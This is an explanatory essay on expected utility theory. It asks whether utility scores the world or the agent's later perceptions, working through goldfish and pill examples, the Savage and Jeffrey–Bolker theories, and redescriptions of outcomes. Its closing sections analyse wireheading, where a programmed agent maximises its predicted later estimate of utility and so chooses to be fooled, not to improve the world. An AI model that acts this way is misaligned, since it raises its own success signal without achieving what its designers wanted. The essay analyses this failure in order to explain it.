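# Whether utility is defined over options or over perceived outcomes, and what follows for decisions involving memory loss and self-location

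## Options, outcomes, perceptions and the expected utility theorem

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out. On the standard account, a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. The usual reason for thinking that an agent has such a function is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It derives the numbers from the agent's preferences between options. This leaves open whether the numbers depend on how the world really turns out or only on what the agent will later experience and believe. The two rarely differ in everyday choices, because people mostly find out how things went, but they do differ for an agent that will forget, that will believe something false, that has copies, or that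 doesn't know where or when it is.

A case from the discussion of Peter de Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009) on the web forum LessWrong separates outcomes from perceptions. Your best friend is dying, and you can use only one of two pills. If he takes pill A, he recovers, but a side effect permanently convinces you that he is dead, and you never meet him again. If you take pill B, he dies, but you go on believing that he is well and living far away, and you occasionally hallucinate a pleasant talk with him. If you choose B, you get a world that is worse by your own standards but will always believe it is the better one.

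The choice between the pills depends on whether the utility function should score the world or the later belief about it. Scoring the world favours pill A, which the commenter who made up the case presumed people would choose. Scoring the belief favours pill B. De Blanc called the belief-scoring kind of function *perception-determined utility*. It is equal for any two outcomes that the agent would perceive alike; pleasure minus pain is an example. *World-determined utility* may differ between such outcomes, as it would for someone who cares how many people are alive.

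### The terms, with one example

Nora is going away for ten days and has an old goldfish that someone must feed. She can ask her neighbour, who charges nothing but is forgetful, or pay a reliable sitter $60. These are her *options*, the things she can choose. An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out in every respect Nora cares about. Three outcomes matter here.

| Outcome | What happens | What Nora finds on her return |
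|---|---|---|
| Kept | The neighbour feeds the fish and it lives | A goldfish, no bill |
| Paid | The sitter feeds the fish and it lives | A goldfish, a bill for $60 |
| Swapped | The neighbour forgets, the fish dies, and the neighbour buys a lookalike and never tells her | A goldfish, no bill |

The right-hand column lists the *perceived outcomes*, meaning the part of each outcome that affects Nora's experience or later beliefs. Kept and swapped are different outcomes with the same perceived outcome.

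A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) defines it as a function that assigns each outcome in a finite set a non-negative number, with the numbers summing to 1. If the neighbour forgets one time in five, asking the neighbour is the lottery (kept 0.8, paid 0, swapped 0.2), and hiring the sitter is (0, 1, 0). Lotteries can also be mixed. If Nora tosses a fair coin to decide whom to ask, she faces the average of the two lists, (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

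The one in five is Nora's own *credence*, her degree of belief expressed as a probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed probabilities that are known from the start, as with dice, and for those the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assumes that a rational agent's credences match the known chances. When the chances are unknown, a stronger result is needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that the statistician Leonard Savage supplied one in 1954. He derived both a utility function and a unique set of credences from preferences alone, provided they satisfy his longer list of axioms.

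The last term, *self-locating uncertainty*, means not knowing who, where or when one is, even if one knows everything else about the world. Suppose Nora sleeps badly in her hotel after crossing several time zones. She knows that she wakes there on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and that she promised to send the neighbour a reminder on Wednesday. She wakes not knowing which of the two mornings it is, and learning more about the fish would not help her find out.

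Philosophers model such possibilities with a *centred world*, which is a complete possible world plus a marked person and time. Nora's two possibilities, waking on Tuesday and waking on Wednesday, are the same world with different marked times.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes the philosopher David Lewis's example of purely self-locating ignorance. Two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which god he is. They know that one of them lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and that the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.

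### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, A ≻ B that the agent strictly prefers A, and A ~ B that the agent is indifferent. The mixture pA + (1−p)C leads to A with probability p and otherwise to C. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize.

1. *Completeness.* The agent can compare any two lotteries: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. *Transitivity.* The ranking has no cycles: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
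3. *Continuity.* No lottery is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.
4. *Independence.* A is preferred to B exactly when a mixture of A with C is preferred to the same mixture of B with C. In symbols, for any C and any p with 0 < p ≤ 1: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

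Published versions of the axioms can contain errors, so anyone copying them should check the details. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* allows p = 0 in the independence axiom. At p = 0 both mixtures are C, so the "if and only if" would make the agent indifferent between all lotteries. Li, who formalised the theorem for the proof checker Lean 4, rightly excludes 0. But Li's continuity axiom requires only A ≽ B ≽ C with A ≻ C, which is too weak a condition. If B = A, some mixture of A with the worse lottery C would have to be preferred to A itself, which independence forbids.

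The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about the final probabilities, not the number of stages in the draw. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists this as a fifth axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, while other presentations build it into the definition of a lottery. According to the HET Website, the list of four axioms comes from a 1967 paper by N. E. Jensen, and the original 1944 axioms did not explicitly include independence.

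Completeness is doubtful for options that differ a great deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of having to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. A well-known defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, ending up where they started but poorer. People object to continuity on the grounds that they would not accept any risk of death to gain $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death.

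Independence draws the most serious objection, from the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In one choice, you can have $2,400 whatever happens, or else a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. Now replace the $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100 with nothing, in both options. You then choose between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. No utility function fits both answers. Taking the sure money requires

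0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

once the shared 66 tickets cancel. The switch requires the same inequality with the sign reversed. Whether this counts against the people or against the axiom is still in dispute.

### The theorem, and how to read off a number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms if and only if some function u on outcomes represents them, in the sense that the agent always prefers the lottery L with the higher value of

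U(L) = Σ p(x) u(x),

where p(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x and the sum runs over all outcomes. The function u is unique up to scale and zero point. If u works then so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and nothing else does.

The core of the proof is to reduce every lottery to a gamble between the best outcome and the worst, which are given utilities 1 and 0. For any outcome x in between, continuity and independence guarantee exactly one probability, u(x), at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. If we replace each prize in a lottery with its matching gamble, independence implies that the new lottery is exactly as good as the original. Every branch of the new lottery ends in either the best outcome or the worst, and the total chance of the best is Σ p(x)u(x). The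 agent prefers gambles on these two outcomes that give a higher chance of the best, and so ranks all lotteries by that sum.

The proof also shows how to measure utility. Nora ranks kept above paid and paid above swapped, so u(kept) = 1 and u(swapped) = 0. To find u(paid), we offer her a choice between paying $60 for the fish to live with certainty and paying nothing for it to live with probability p. She prefers the gamble at p = 0.95, prefers to pay at p = 0.8, and is indifferent at p = 0.9, so u(paid) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Her credence that the neighbour will forget is 0.2, so asking him has expected utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. This is less than u(paid), so she should hire the sitter. Asking the neighbour would be better only if her credence that he will forget were below 0.1.

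The method also assigns utilities to outcomes better or worse than the two fixed points. Suppose Nora would like it even better if the neighbour fed the fish and also mended the leaking filter. If she is indifferent between kept for certain and a gamble with equal chances of that outcome and swapped, then half the outcome's utility equals 1, so its utility is 2. Suppose instead that the worst case is a flooded flat. If she is indifferent between swapped for certain and a gamble with probability 3/4 of kept and 1/4 of the flood, then 0 = 3/4 + u(flood)/4, so the flood has utility −3.

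A ranking of outcomes is not enough to compare gambles by their average score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with two even gambles, one with prizes that score 2 and 4 and the other with prizes that score 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. If the scores record only an order, the 5 can be relabelled as 10, and the second gamble then comes out ahead with an average of 5. Indifference between sure things and gambles rules out such relabelling because it fixes the relative distances between scores.

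The zero point and unit of the utility scale remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. In the entry's example, a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then has utility 3/4 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and utility 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. The traveller makes the same choices on either scale.

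Nora's 0.9 therefore does not measure her happiness. *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), a LessWrong post on common misreadings of the theory, stresses that this kind of utility describes decisions, not well-being, and applies to whole outcomes rather than single items such as a fish or a banknote. The post adds that the agent must know the probabilities in the gambles used to measure utility and must not care what device generates them. If Nora enjoys coin tosses for their own sake, her answers will reflect her feelings about coin tosses as well as the fish.

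### Options or perceived outcomes

The question came up again on LessWrong in March 2010, in JGWeissman's *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility* (2010). JGWeissman imagined a programmer building an agent that can either improve the world or make itself falsely believe that the world is even better than that. An agent that maximises the utility it expects to calculate later will choose the false belief. JGWeissman concluded that anyone who cares about the state of the world should maximise expected utility instead. One reader pointed out that de Blanc's post had already discussed similar ideas.

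Another reader, commenting under JGWeissman's post, tied the distinction to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The theorem was this reader's main reason for believing that they had a utility function at all, since they tried to conform to its axioms. They argued that the theorem's utility function is "a function defined on options, not on perceived outcomes". On this view, one by definition maximises expected utility, not the expected perception of utility. The reader allowed one exception, for cases where preferences "happen to only depend on your future perceptions".

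The first half of this is a fair account of the mathematics. The theorem starts with preferences between lotteries and derives the utilities of outcomes from them. The HET Website notes that this looks odd, since people eat apples and not probabilities. So if Nora would choose kept over swapped when offered each for certain, then u(kept) must exceed u(swapped), even though she will never be able to tell them apart. Her own preference therefore makes her utility world-determined.

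The exception in brackets is important because the theorem applies to any finite set of outcomes and puts no restriction on what they describe. A second owner, Paul, might care only about what he will find when he gets home. He then assigns the same utility to kept and swapped, and should ask the neighbour even if he is certain that the fish will die. His preferences can satisfy all four axioms, so the theorem alone does not show that he is making an error. It does show that having a utility function does not imply that the function scores the agent's perceptions.

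At the end of the comment, the reader imagines a version of the axioms that mentions only what the agent will later perceive. Faced with a thought experiment about memory loss, the reader writes, "I would not be intentionally not following them". The reader probably means that they would knowingly break the restated axioms, although the double negative literally denies this. That reading fits the rest of the comment. Someone who cares about what happens during a period they will later forget can strictly prefer one option to another even when both leave exactly the same perceptions afterwards, and axioms stated only in terms of those later perceptions don't allow such a preference.

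## Deciding what the utility function may depend on

Nora and Paul can both satisfy the axioms because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes the set of outcomes as given. If Nora had listed only "a goldfish and no bill" and "a goldfish and a bill", her utility function could not reflect whether the fish in the tank was her own. The longer list, with kept, paid and swapped, is safer to start from because it lets Nora distinguish outcomes that Paul can still score alike.

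To state the difference exactly, let o be the function that takes each outcome to what the agent perceives in it. Utility is perception-determined if there is some function v such that, for every outcome x,

u(x) = v(o(x)).

Paul's utility has this form, with v(goldfish, no bill) = 1 and v(goldfish, bill) = 0. Nora's utility doesn't have this form, because o(kept) = o(swapped) for her but u(kept) = 1 and u(swapped) = 0, and v cannot return two values for one input.

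The restriction carries over from outcomes to options. If u has this form, the expected utility of a lottery L is

U(L) = Σ P(y) v(y),

where the sum runs over perceived outcomes and P(y) is the total probability of all the outcomes that the agent would perceive as y. Only these totals matter, which is why Paul doesn't mind whether the neighbour is careful.

The formula does not specify what o includes. Utility is *whole-experience utility* if o includes every experience, even those the agent later forgets, and *final-memory utility* if o includes only what the agent remembers or believes at the end. An hour of pain that a drug later erases from memory lowers whole-experience utility but may not change final-memory utility.

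### The argument from the state of one's mind

Some people hold that every utility function must have the form v(o(x)). De Blanc's *The Domain of Your Utility Function* presents their argument in order to refute it. The argument starts from the true causal claim that your mental state *screens off* the outside world from your decisions, which means that once we know your mental state, learning more about the world doesn't help us predict what you will choose. Nora's choice, for example, depends on her credence that the neighbour will forget, whether or not he really will. Proponents infer that the input to a utility function must be a mental state, and hence that you can only choose between experiences you anticipate. If you say that you would die to save other people, they answer that you must expect enough satisfaction in your last moments to outweigh the life you would give up.

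De Blanc thought this was bad psychology. He doubted that anyone can feel a lifetime's worth of satisfaction in a few moments, and guessed that brains count pain and joy in something like tally marks, which would keep the totals small. He admitted he had no good reference for this guess. His main reply doesn't depend on it and concerns the structure of the calculation.

The argument confuses the mind that calculates expected utility with the later minds it imagines. When you calculate an expected utility, your present mind imagines possible futures and scores them. Each future includes a later version of you, and a perception-determined function scores the future by what that later self feels and believes. But a score can also depend on anything else in the imagined future, such as how many people are alive and how many of them have ice cream, and the resulting preferences will still satisfy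 the axioms.

Let m be your present mental state. Screening off implies that your choice is f(m) for some function f. This restricts the input of f, but the conclusion, u(x) = v(o(x)), restricts the input of a different function, u, so it doesn't follow. Nora's m contains a credence of 0.2, ideas of three outcomes, and a utility for each. In one of those outcomes a fish dies and she never hears about it, but she can think of that outcome now, so the utility she gives it can affect her choice.

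One reader of the post objected that nobody can refute a utility function's domain, because an agent could coherently care only about how many paperclips it seems to see. This is correct, and Paul is such an agent. But as another reader pointed out, de Blanc was attacking only the step from "we can only evaluate things with our minds" to "we can only care about states of our minds".

In another reply under the post, a commenter mildly defends the argument by moving the reward to the present. On this view, people say they would die for others because it pleases them now to think of themselves as that sort of person, and if the day came, they would do it because betraying that self-image would hurt more than dying. This may be true of some people. But if the self-image were all that mattered to them, they should be just as content with a drug that gave them the self-image while the others drowned.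 Utility theory doesn't determine whether they would be, because that depends on the people themselves.

### Evidence for an outcome and the value of it

Another objection in the same discussion is that utility functions can only take sense data as inputs. If we count introspection as a kind of inner sense, an agent learns about the world only through such data. On this view, an agent would have to reconstruct the world from its perceptions before it could calculate a world-determined function, so any such function it could calculate would really be perception-determined.

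Nora's numbers provide a test. Suppose she scores the perceived outcome "a goldfish and no bill" by estimating what lies behind it. If the neighbour forgets with probability q, her estimate is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 = 1 − q.

The estimate is 0.8 for her actual neighbour, 1 for a perfectly reliable one and 0 for a hopeless one. No single value of v fits all three cases, because the estimate changes with her credence even though what she cares about stays the same.

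The objector can answer by enlarging the sense data to cover everything Nora has ever perceived, including the neighbour's past record and her own choice. If she starts from fixed credences and never forgets anything, her estimate of u becomes a function of her whole history of perceptions. By the law of total expectation, the average of that estimate over all the histories she might have equals the average of u, so maximising one maximises the other. So the objector is right that, for such an agent, a function of perceptions can reproduce every choice.

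It still isn't a good account of what the agent values, because two owners who care about exactly the same thing but trust the neighbour to different degrees would have different utility functions. The estimate must also be based on the full history and the agent's present credences. In the case of the dying friend, that history includes your swallowing pill B, so on that evidence the friend is dead, even though the person you become will believe he is alive and well. A doctor who can learn a patient's temperature only from a thermometer may still want the patient to get better, and holding the thermometer under a cold tap would not achieve that.

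There can still be practical reasons to use utility functions that depend only on perceptions. One commenter said that the writers on AI they had seen assume such functions did so in order to prove theorems, not out of confusion.

### What three theories attach utility to

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is one of several ways to derive utilities from preferences. The main alternatives are Savage's theory and the one developed in the 1960s by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The three theories differ in what the agent has preferences about, and this affects how much can be included in an outcome without causing problems for the theory.

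| Theory | What the agent ranks | What carries utility | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries | The prizes | Given in advance |
| Savage | Acts, as functions from states to consequences | The consequences | Derived from preferences |
| Jeffrey–Bolker | Propositions, including "I do this" | Every proposition the agent thinks possible | Derived from preferences, but not always uniquely |

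In Savage's theory, a *state* is a way the world might be that the agent doesn't control, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Asking the neighbour assigns *kept* to the state where he would remember and *swapped* to the state where he would forget. Hiring the sitter assigns *paid* to both. The expected utility of an act f is Σ u(f(s))P(s), which again gives 0.8 for asking the neighbour and 0.9 for hiring the sitter.

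Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, shows why consequences must be defined carefully with the example of someone who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If owning the suit were a consequence, its value would depend on whether the picnic was near water, which one of his axioms forbids. He therefore treats buying the suit as an act, with consequences such as a refreshing swim with friends, and buying the racket as an act that might lead to sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with it while the friends swim. Consequences need not be experiences like these, because the axiom requires only that a consequence be equally good in whatever state it occurs. "My fish dies and I never find out" can also meet this requirement.

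Savage's theorem needs preferences over every possible act, meaning every function from states to consequences, including some that make no sense. Adding detail to the consequences creates more of these impossible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives the example of someone choosing between cocoa and lemonade. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the consequence has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then there must be an act that has this consequence when the weather is cold. Similarly, Nora would have to rank an act that returns swapped in both states, so that the neighbour forgets the fish even in the state where he remembers it.

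Savage meant his theory to apply only within a "small world", an artificially limited set of possibilities. He could give no general rule for choosing a small world, which was a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to use the theory outside a small world, and that many of his followers use it everywhere.

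Jeffrey and Bolker drop the separation between acts, states and consequences. All of them are propositions, and the desirability of a proposition p is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if p were true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) P(pᵢ | p).

"I ask the neighbour" could be true whether the fish is kept or swapped, so its desirability is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The same formula applies to things that Nora doesn't choose. "I come home to a goldfish and no bill" also has desirability 0.8, which is the estimate from the previous section. So in this theory a perceived outcome can have value as news about the fish, even for someone with world-determined utility.

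In Jeffrey's theory, an agent has to rank only propositions to which it gives nonzero probability, so it no longer has to rank impossible acts. But the same preferences can fit two different probability functions, which may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. The theory also needs an axiom, Impartiality, that has little to recommend it on its own. Jeffrey acknowledged that "the axiom is there because we need it". The philosopher James Joyce doesn't regard the loss of uniqueness as a defect, since he sees no reason to expect sensible conditions on someone's preferences to reveal exactly what they believe.

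If an option is a proposition, it also matters which proposition it is. In *Objects of Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2020) describes a walker who wonders whether to eat a berry from a shrub. It is a blueberry, but the walker thinks it may be a poisonous tutsan berry. If we call the option "eat a blueberry", the chance of poisoning given that option is about zero, so eating looks fine even to a walker who is nearly sure that the berry is poisonous. The option has to be something like "eat a berry from this shrub". An option can't contain facts that the agent doesn't have when choosing, although an outcome can contain facts that the agent will never learn.

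### When the outcome includes how it came about

All three theories allow utility to depend on perceptions, but none requires it. The case of a parent with a car to give away shows that this freedom has its own danger.

A parent has no preference between her son getting a car (S) and her daughter getting it (D), but would rather toss a fair coin than give it directly to either of them. The independence axiom rules this out. If S and D are equally good, replacing D with an even chance of S or D can't be an improvement. If u(S) = u(D) = 1, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving the car directly. Even if she slightly preferred that one child get the car, the toss couldn't be worth more than giving it to that child, because an average never exceeds the larger of the two numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* tells the story with a treat instead of a car, credits it to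 the economist Mark Machina, and finds it absurd to claim that a rational agent can't value fairness.

The obvious repair is to describe the outcomes more fully. Let S* be "the son gets the car after a fair toss" and D* the same for the daughter. The toss is then a lottery over S* and D*, which can have higher utilities than S and D. We can measure the difference. Suppose the parent would accept a chance of up to 1/6 that neither child gets the car in order to have a toss. If no car has utility 0 and a direct gift has utility 1, then (5/6) × u(S*) = 1, so u(S*) = 1.2. The toss is therefore worth 1.2, and she can prefer it to a direct gift without breaking any axiom.

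*VNM expected utility theory* calls this the most natural fix, but warns that it undermines the theorem, since the parent now cares where the randomness comes from. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that S now means the son gets the car without a toss. A lottery with S as a prize would therefore be a chance process leading to something that can happen only without one, and the parent can hardly have a view about how good that would be. The measurement above avoided the problem because every prize in it came after a toss and S was offered for certain. But the theorem needs preferences over all the lotteries, including the impossible ones. Savage's theory has the same problem. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory avoids it by using the proposition "the son gets the car directly or the daughter does", which the parent might hear from a relative who couldn't remember which child it was.

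Including feelings in the outcomes can't always reconcile people's choices with expected utility theory. In Allais's problem, people who prefer the sure $2,400 in one choice and the riskier prize in the other are often said to be avoiding regret, and we could include that regret in the outcome. But the textbook also imagines someone near the end of life who faces an Allais-style choice. The draw will take place after this person's death, and the money will go to the person's children, who will never learn how the amount was decided. Nobody will feel regret, yet the person may still want to avoid the gamble. The outcome then has to include the fact that the person took an avoidable risk, even though no one will experience that fact afterwards.

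### The charge of emptiness

If outcomes can include the way the agent chose, almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. A commenter on de Blanc's post gave a general method for constructing one, which assigns utility 1 to following whatever rule the agent follows and 0 to anything else. Even circular preferences can be made to fit. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't rank the three consistently, but the circle disappears if "A when B was on offer" and "A when C was on offer" count as different outcomes. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without some constraint on redescribing outcomes, the theory becomes empty, both as an account of what people do and as a standard for what they should do.

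The recipe also makes it hard to distinguish perception-determined from world-determined utility. When you give your friend pill A, you perceive yourself doing it. If we let o record that moment, v can assign 1 to it and 0 to everything else, and the choice that seemed to show concern for the friend then maximises a function of your own experience. We can't tell from this choice alone which description is right. We would have to see what you do when you can have the experience or save your friend, but not both.

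A single choice is generally poor evidence of what someone values. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, gives the example of a person who takes an apple and leaves a banana. The person may like apples better, want to leave Schwarz the banana, or simply take whatever is on the left. A preference for taking an apple over taking a banana on a Monday afternoon in Paris, when these two were on offer, is consistent with all three explanations, but it predicts nothing because no one will ever face that choice again. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people value only bundles of goods, which gives definite predictions but misdescribes most people.

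Several philosophers have proposed limits between these extremes. In 1991, John Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This allows the parent's distinction, since it is reasonable to care about fairness. It presumably doesn't allow a distinction between getting a car on a Tuesday and getting an identical car on a Wednesday, if someone prefers Tuesday for no further reason. The philosopher Lara Buchak extracted other proposals, based on the agent's own attitudes, from work by James Dreier and Philip Pettit. Dreier's distinguishes outcomes if the agent actually prefers one to the other, and Pettit's does so if they differ in some property that the agent wants or wants to avoid.

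Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find all of these inadequate. They think "rational" in Broome's rule is ambiguous, since it can mean that a preference fits the agent's other attitudes or that it is justified in its own right. They also endorse an objection from Dreier that seems to me the most damaging.

A reason that would justify a choice may not be the reason this agent had, and an agent who breaks the axioms by mistake, without ever thinking about fairness, shouldn't be credited with a concern for it. Dreier's own rule avoids this problem but requires finding out what the agent really prefers. That is easy enough for a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness, but much harder in Allais's problem, where the agent may not even understand the distinction the theorist wants to draw. They argue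 that Pettit's rule is much the same as Dreier's, because the properties people want are their reasons for preferring one outcome to another. Of the three rules, they would choose Dreier's.

In the goldfish case, Dreier's rule lets Nora treat kept and swapped as different outcomes and lets Paul treat them as the same one. Broome's rule gives everyone the same answer, which depends on whether it is rational to care about a difference you will never detect. Someone who thinks it isn't would have to merge the two outcomes, and Nora's utility would then be perception-determined regardless of what she wanted. Broome's rule therefore can't settle what utility may depend on, because we have to settle much of that question before we can apply it.

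Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, makes a related objection to Broome's rule. Someone might prefer x to y although rationality requires indifference, and so choose x whenever they can and even pay for it. Broome's rule gives x and y the same utility, so paying for x looks like a failure to maximise utility. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that this person pursues what they want perfectly well, but that the want is irrational. He would put no substantive limit on outcomes. For him, an outcome can be a complete possible world or a proposition specific enough to settle everything the agent cares about.

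Baccelli and Mongin raise further objections that no rule for dividing outcomes would answer. Redescriptions are often incomplete. If we add regret to the $0 on ticket 1 in Allais's problem, we should also add some to the $2,400 on tickets 2 to 34, where the cautious chooser has just missed $2,500, and the verdict then depends on which regret is worse. A redescription also tends to save an axiom by making it irrelevant. Once $0 with regret and plain $0 are different prizes, independence no longer connects the two choices, so it permits the usual answers without explaining them. Baccelli and Mongin would rather test each redescription against a worked-out theory of regret or of politeness. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) had already criticised Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* for largely endorsing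 the strategy of redescribing outcomes.

Schwarz regards much of this dispute as verbal. Economists need a utility function restricted to goods in order to derive laws of supply and demand. That restriction would be a mistake for philosophers, who want a general account of how to pursue any goal given one's beliefs. Schwarz accepts that this general account rules out no behaviour on its own.

Expected utility theory rules out many choices once we add what we know about the agent. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of players at a world chess championship, who we can safely assume want to win and can see where the pieces are. Many possible moves would then fail to maximise expected utility. The same is true of the parent's choices about the car once we have measured how much she values a toss. If u(S*) = u(D*) = 1.2, a toss with a one-in-five chance that neither child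 gets the car is worth only 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so she should turn it down and give the car to one of them directly. If she accepts it, we can save the theory by adding a new outcome only if we keep that outcome and its utility in every other choice she makes.

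## Calculating with present beliefs rather than predicted future beliefs

An agent can know exactly what its utility function depends on and still choose badly if it averages that function over the wrong beliefs. JGWeissman's post shows how by comparing two programs with the same utility function over states of the universe. Both contain a routine, CalculateUtility, that calculates that function's value from what the agent knows at the time.

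An agent using the *later-estimate procedure* predicts, for each option, what CalculateUtility will return after the agent has acted, and picks the option with the highest predicted value. An agent using the *present-estimate procedure* predicts what each option will bring about, runs CalculateUtility on that prediction now, and picks the option with the highest result.

Suppose option A leads to an outcome worth 2 but leaves the agent convinced that it achieved one worth 9. Option B leads to an outcome worth 5, and the agent will know it.

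| Option | Present estimate | Predicted later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 |

The later-estimate procedure picks A, which leaves the agent 3 worse off by its own utility function than B, the option the present-estimate procedure picks. This can happen even if the deception isn't certain. If A fools the agent with probability p, and the agent otherwise discovers the truth, the predicted later estimate of A is 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p. This exceeds B's 5 once p is above 3/7, while the present estimate of A stays at 2.

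JGWeissman called this sort of problem *wireheading*, which broadly means raising a signal of success without achieving what the signal was meant to track. The name goes back to an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard 2013) describes how a rat in the experiment pushed a bar that sent current through a wire to the reward centre of its brain.

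### A procedure that changes the utility function

The later-estimate procedure amounts to replacing the utility function with another one. Let û(x) be the number that CalculateUtility will return if outcome x comes about. The procedure then maximises

Σ P(x | a) û(x),

where P(x | a) is the agent's present credence that option a will lead to x. This is an ordinary expected utility calculated with present beliefs, except that û has taken the place of u. Since û depends only on the agent's state of mind at the end, it is a final-memory utility. A programmer who wanted an agent to care about the world has therefore built one that acts as if it cared only about its later opinion of the world.

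Choosing A is no mistake for an agent who really has preferences of that kind. Paul is such an agent, and he too chooses with his present beliefs, by predicting what he will find when he gets home. The advice to use present beliefs applies whatever the utility function depends on, and an agent can follow it while valuing a later belief for its own sake.

It can be hard to tell which function a person has. A commenter on JGWeissman's post observed that happiness can be seen as utility itself or as a fallible detector of it. Someone who takes the first view is open to wireheading, and drugs are the closest thing to it available. The commenter thought that someone who takes the second view should regard most entertainment as counterfeit. Someone replied that this depends on what else the person values. For instance, they may want to see a good film, not just feel as if they had seen one.

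### Whether an agent can foresee being fooled

Another commenter objected that a rational agent could never detect an option like A. It would have to infer that A leads to an outcome worth 2 and also that A leads to one worth 9, and it can't consistently believe both. The answer in the thread was that the agent infers two different things:

- A leads to an outcome worth 2.
- After taking A, I will believe that A led to an outcome worth 9.

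These are compatible, because one describes the outcome and the other describes a later state of mind.

The objector was thinking of a program that believes a statement whenever the statement is in its database. If such a program has the goal of making a statement true, anything that writes the statement into the database achieves the goal. The objector also couldn't see how a program could work out that it was going to believe something without already believing it. Another reader replied that a proof that I will answer "42" is not a proof that the answer is 42. That reader connected the point with Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits a formal system's ability to prove that whatever it proves is true.

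The objector asked for an example in which the agent doesn't simply detect an error in its own reasoning and leave it uncorrected. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, recounts an existing one, David Christensen's story of a drug, LSQ, that makes people believe to degree 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ, your credence that you can fly is close to zero now, but you can predict that it will be 0.99. The error will occur in your later reasoning, so there is nothing to correct in your present reasoning.

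I think the objection holds for one type of program but not for rational agents. A program that stores only bare statements can't represent its own future mistakes. To do that, it needs a separate kind of entry that records who believes a statement and when.

### When the two procedures agree

In a footnote, JGWeissman explains that a programmer might have expected the later-estimate procedure to work because we build agents to have beliefs that match the world. If the match is close enough, the two procedures give the same answer, and we can work out how close it has to be.

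Let q be the credences that the agent will have after acting. It doesn't yet know which q this will be. The present estimate of option a is

V(a) = Σₓ P(x | a) u(x),

and the expected later estimate is

W(a) = Σ_q P(q | a) Σₓ q(x) u(x).

Two conditions make these equal. The later credences must be *calibrated*, so that P(x | q) = q(x): on the supposition that it will have credences q, the agent now gives each outcome the same probability that q does. The agent must also still know which option it took, so that P(a | q) = 1 for every q it might have after taking a. Adding a to the supposition then changes nothing, and P(x | a, q) = q(x). Substituting this into W gives

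W(a) = Σ_q P(q | a) Σₓ P(x | a, q) u(x) = Σₓ P(x | a) u(x) = V(a).

The last step applies the law of iterated expectations. If we average a quantity within each possible state of later knowledge and then average the results over those states, we get the overall average.

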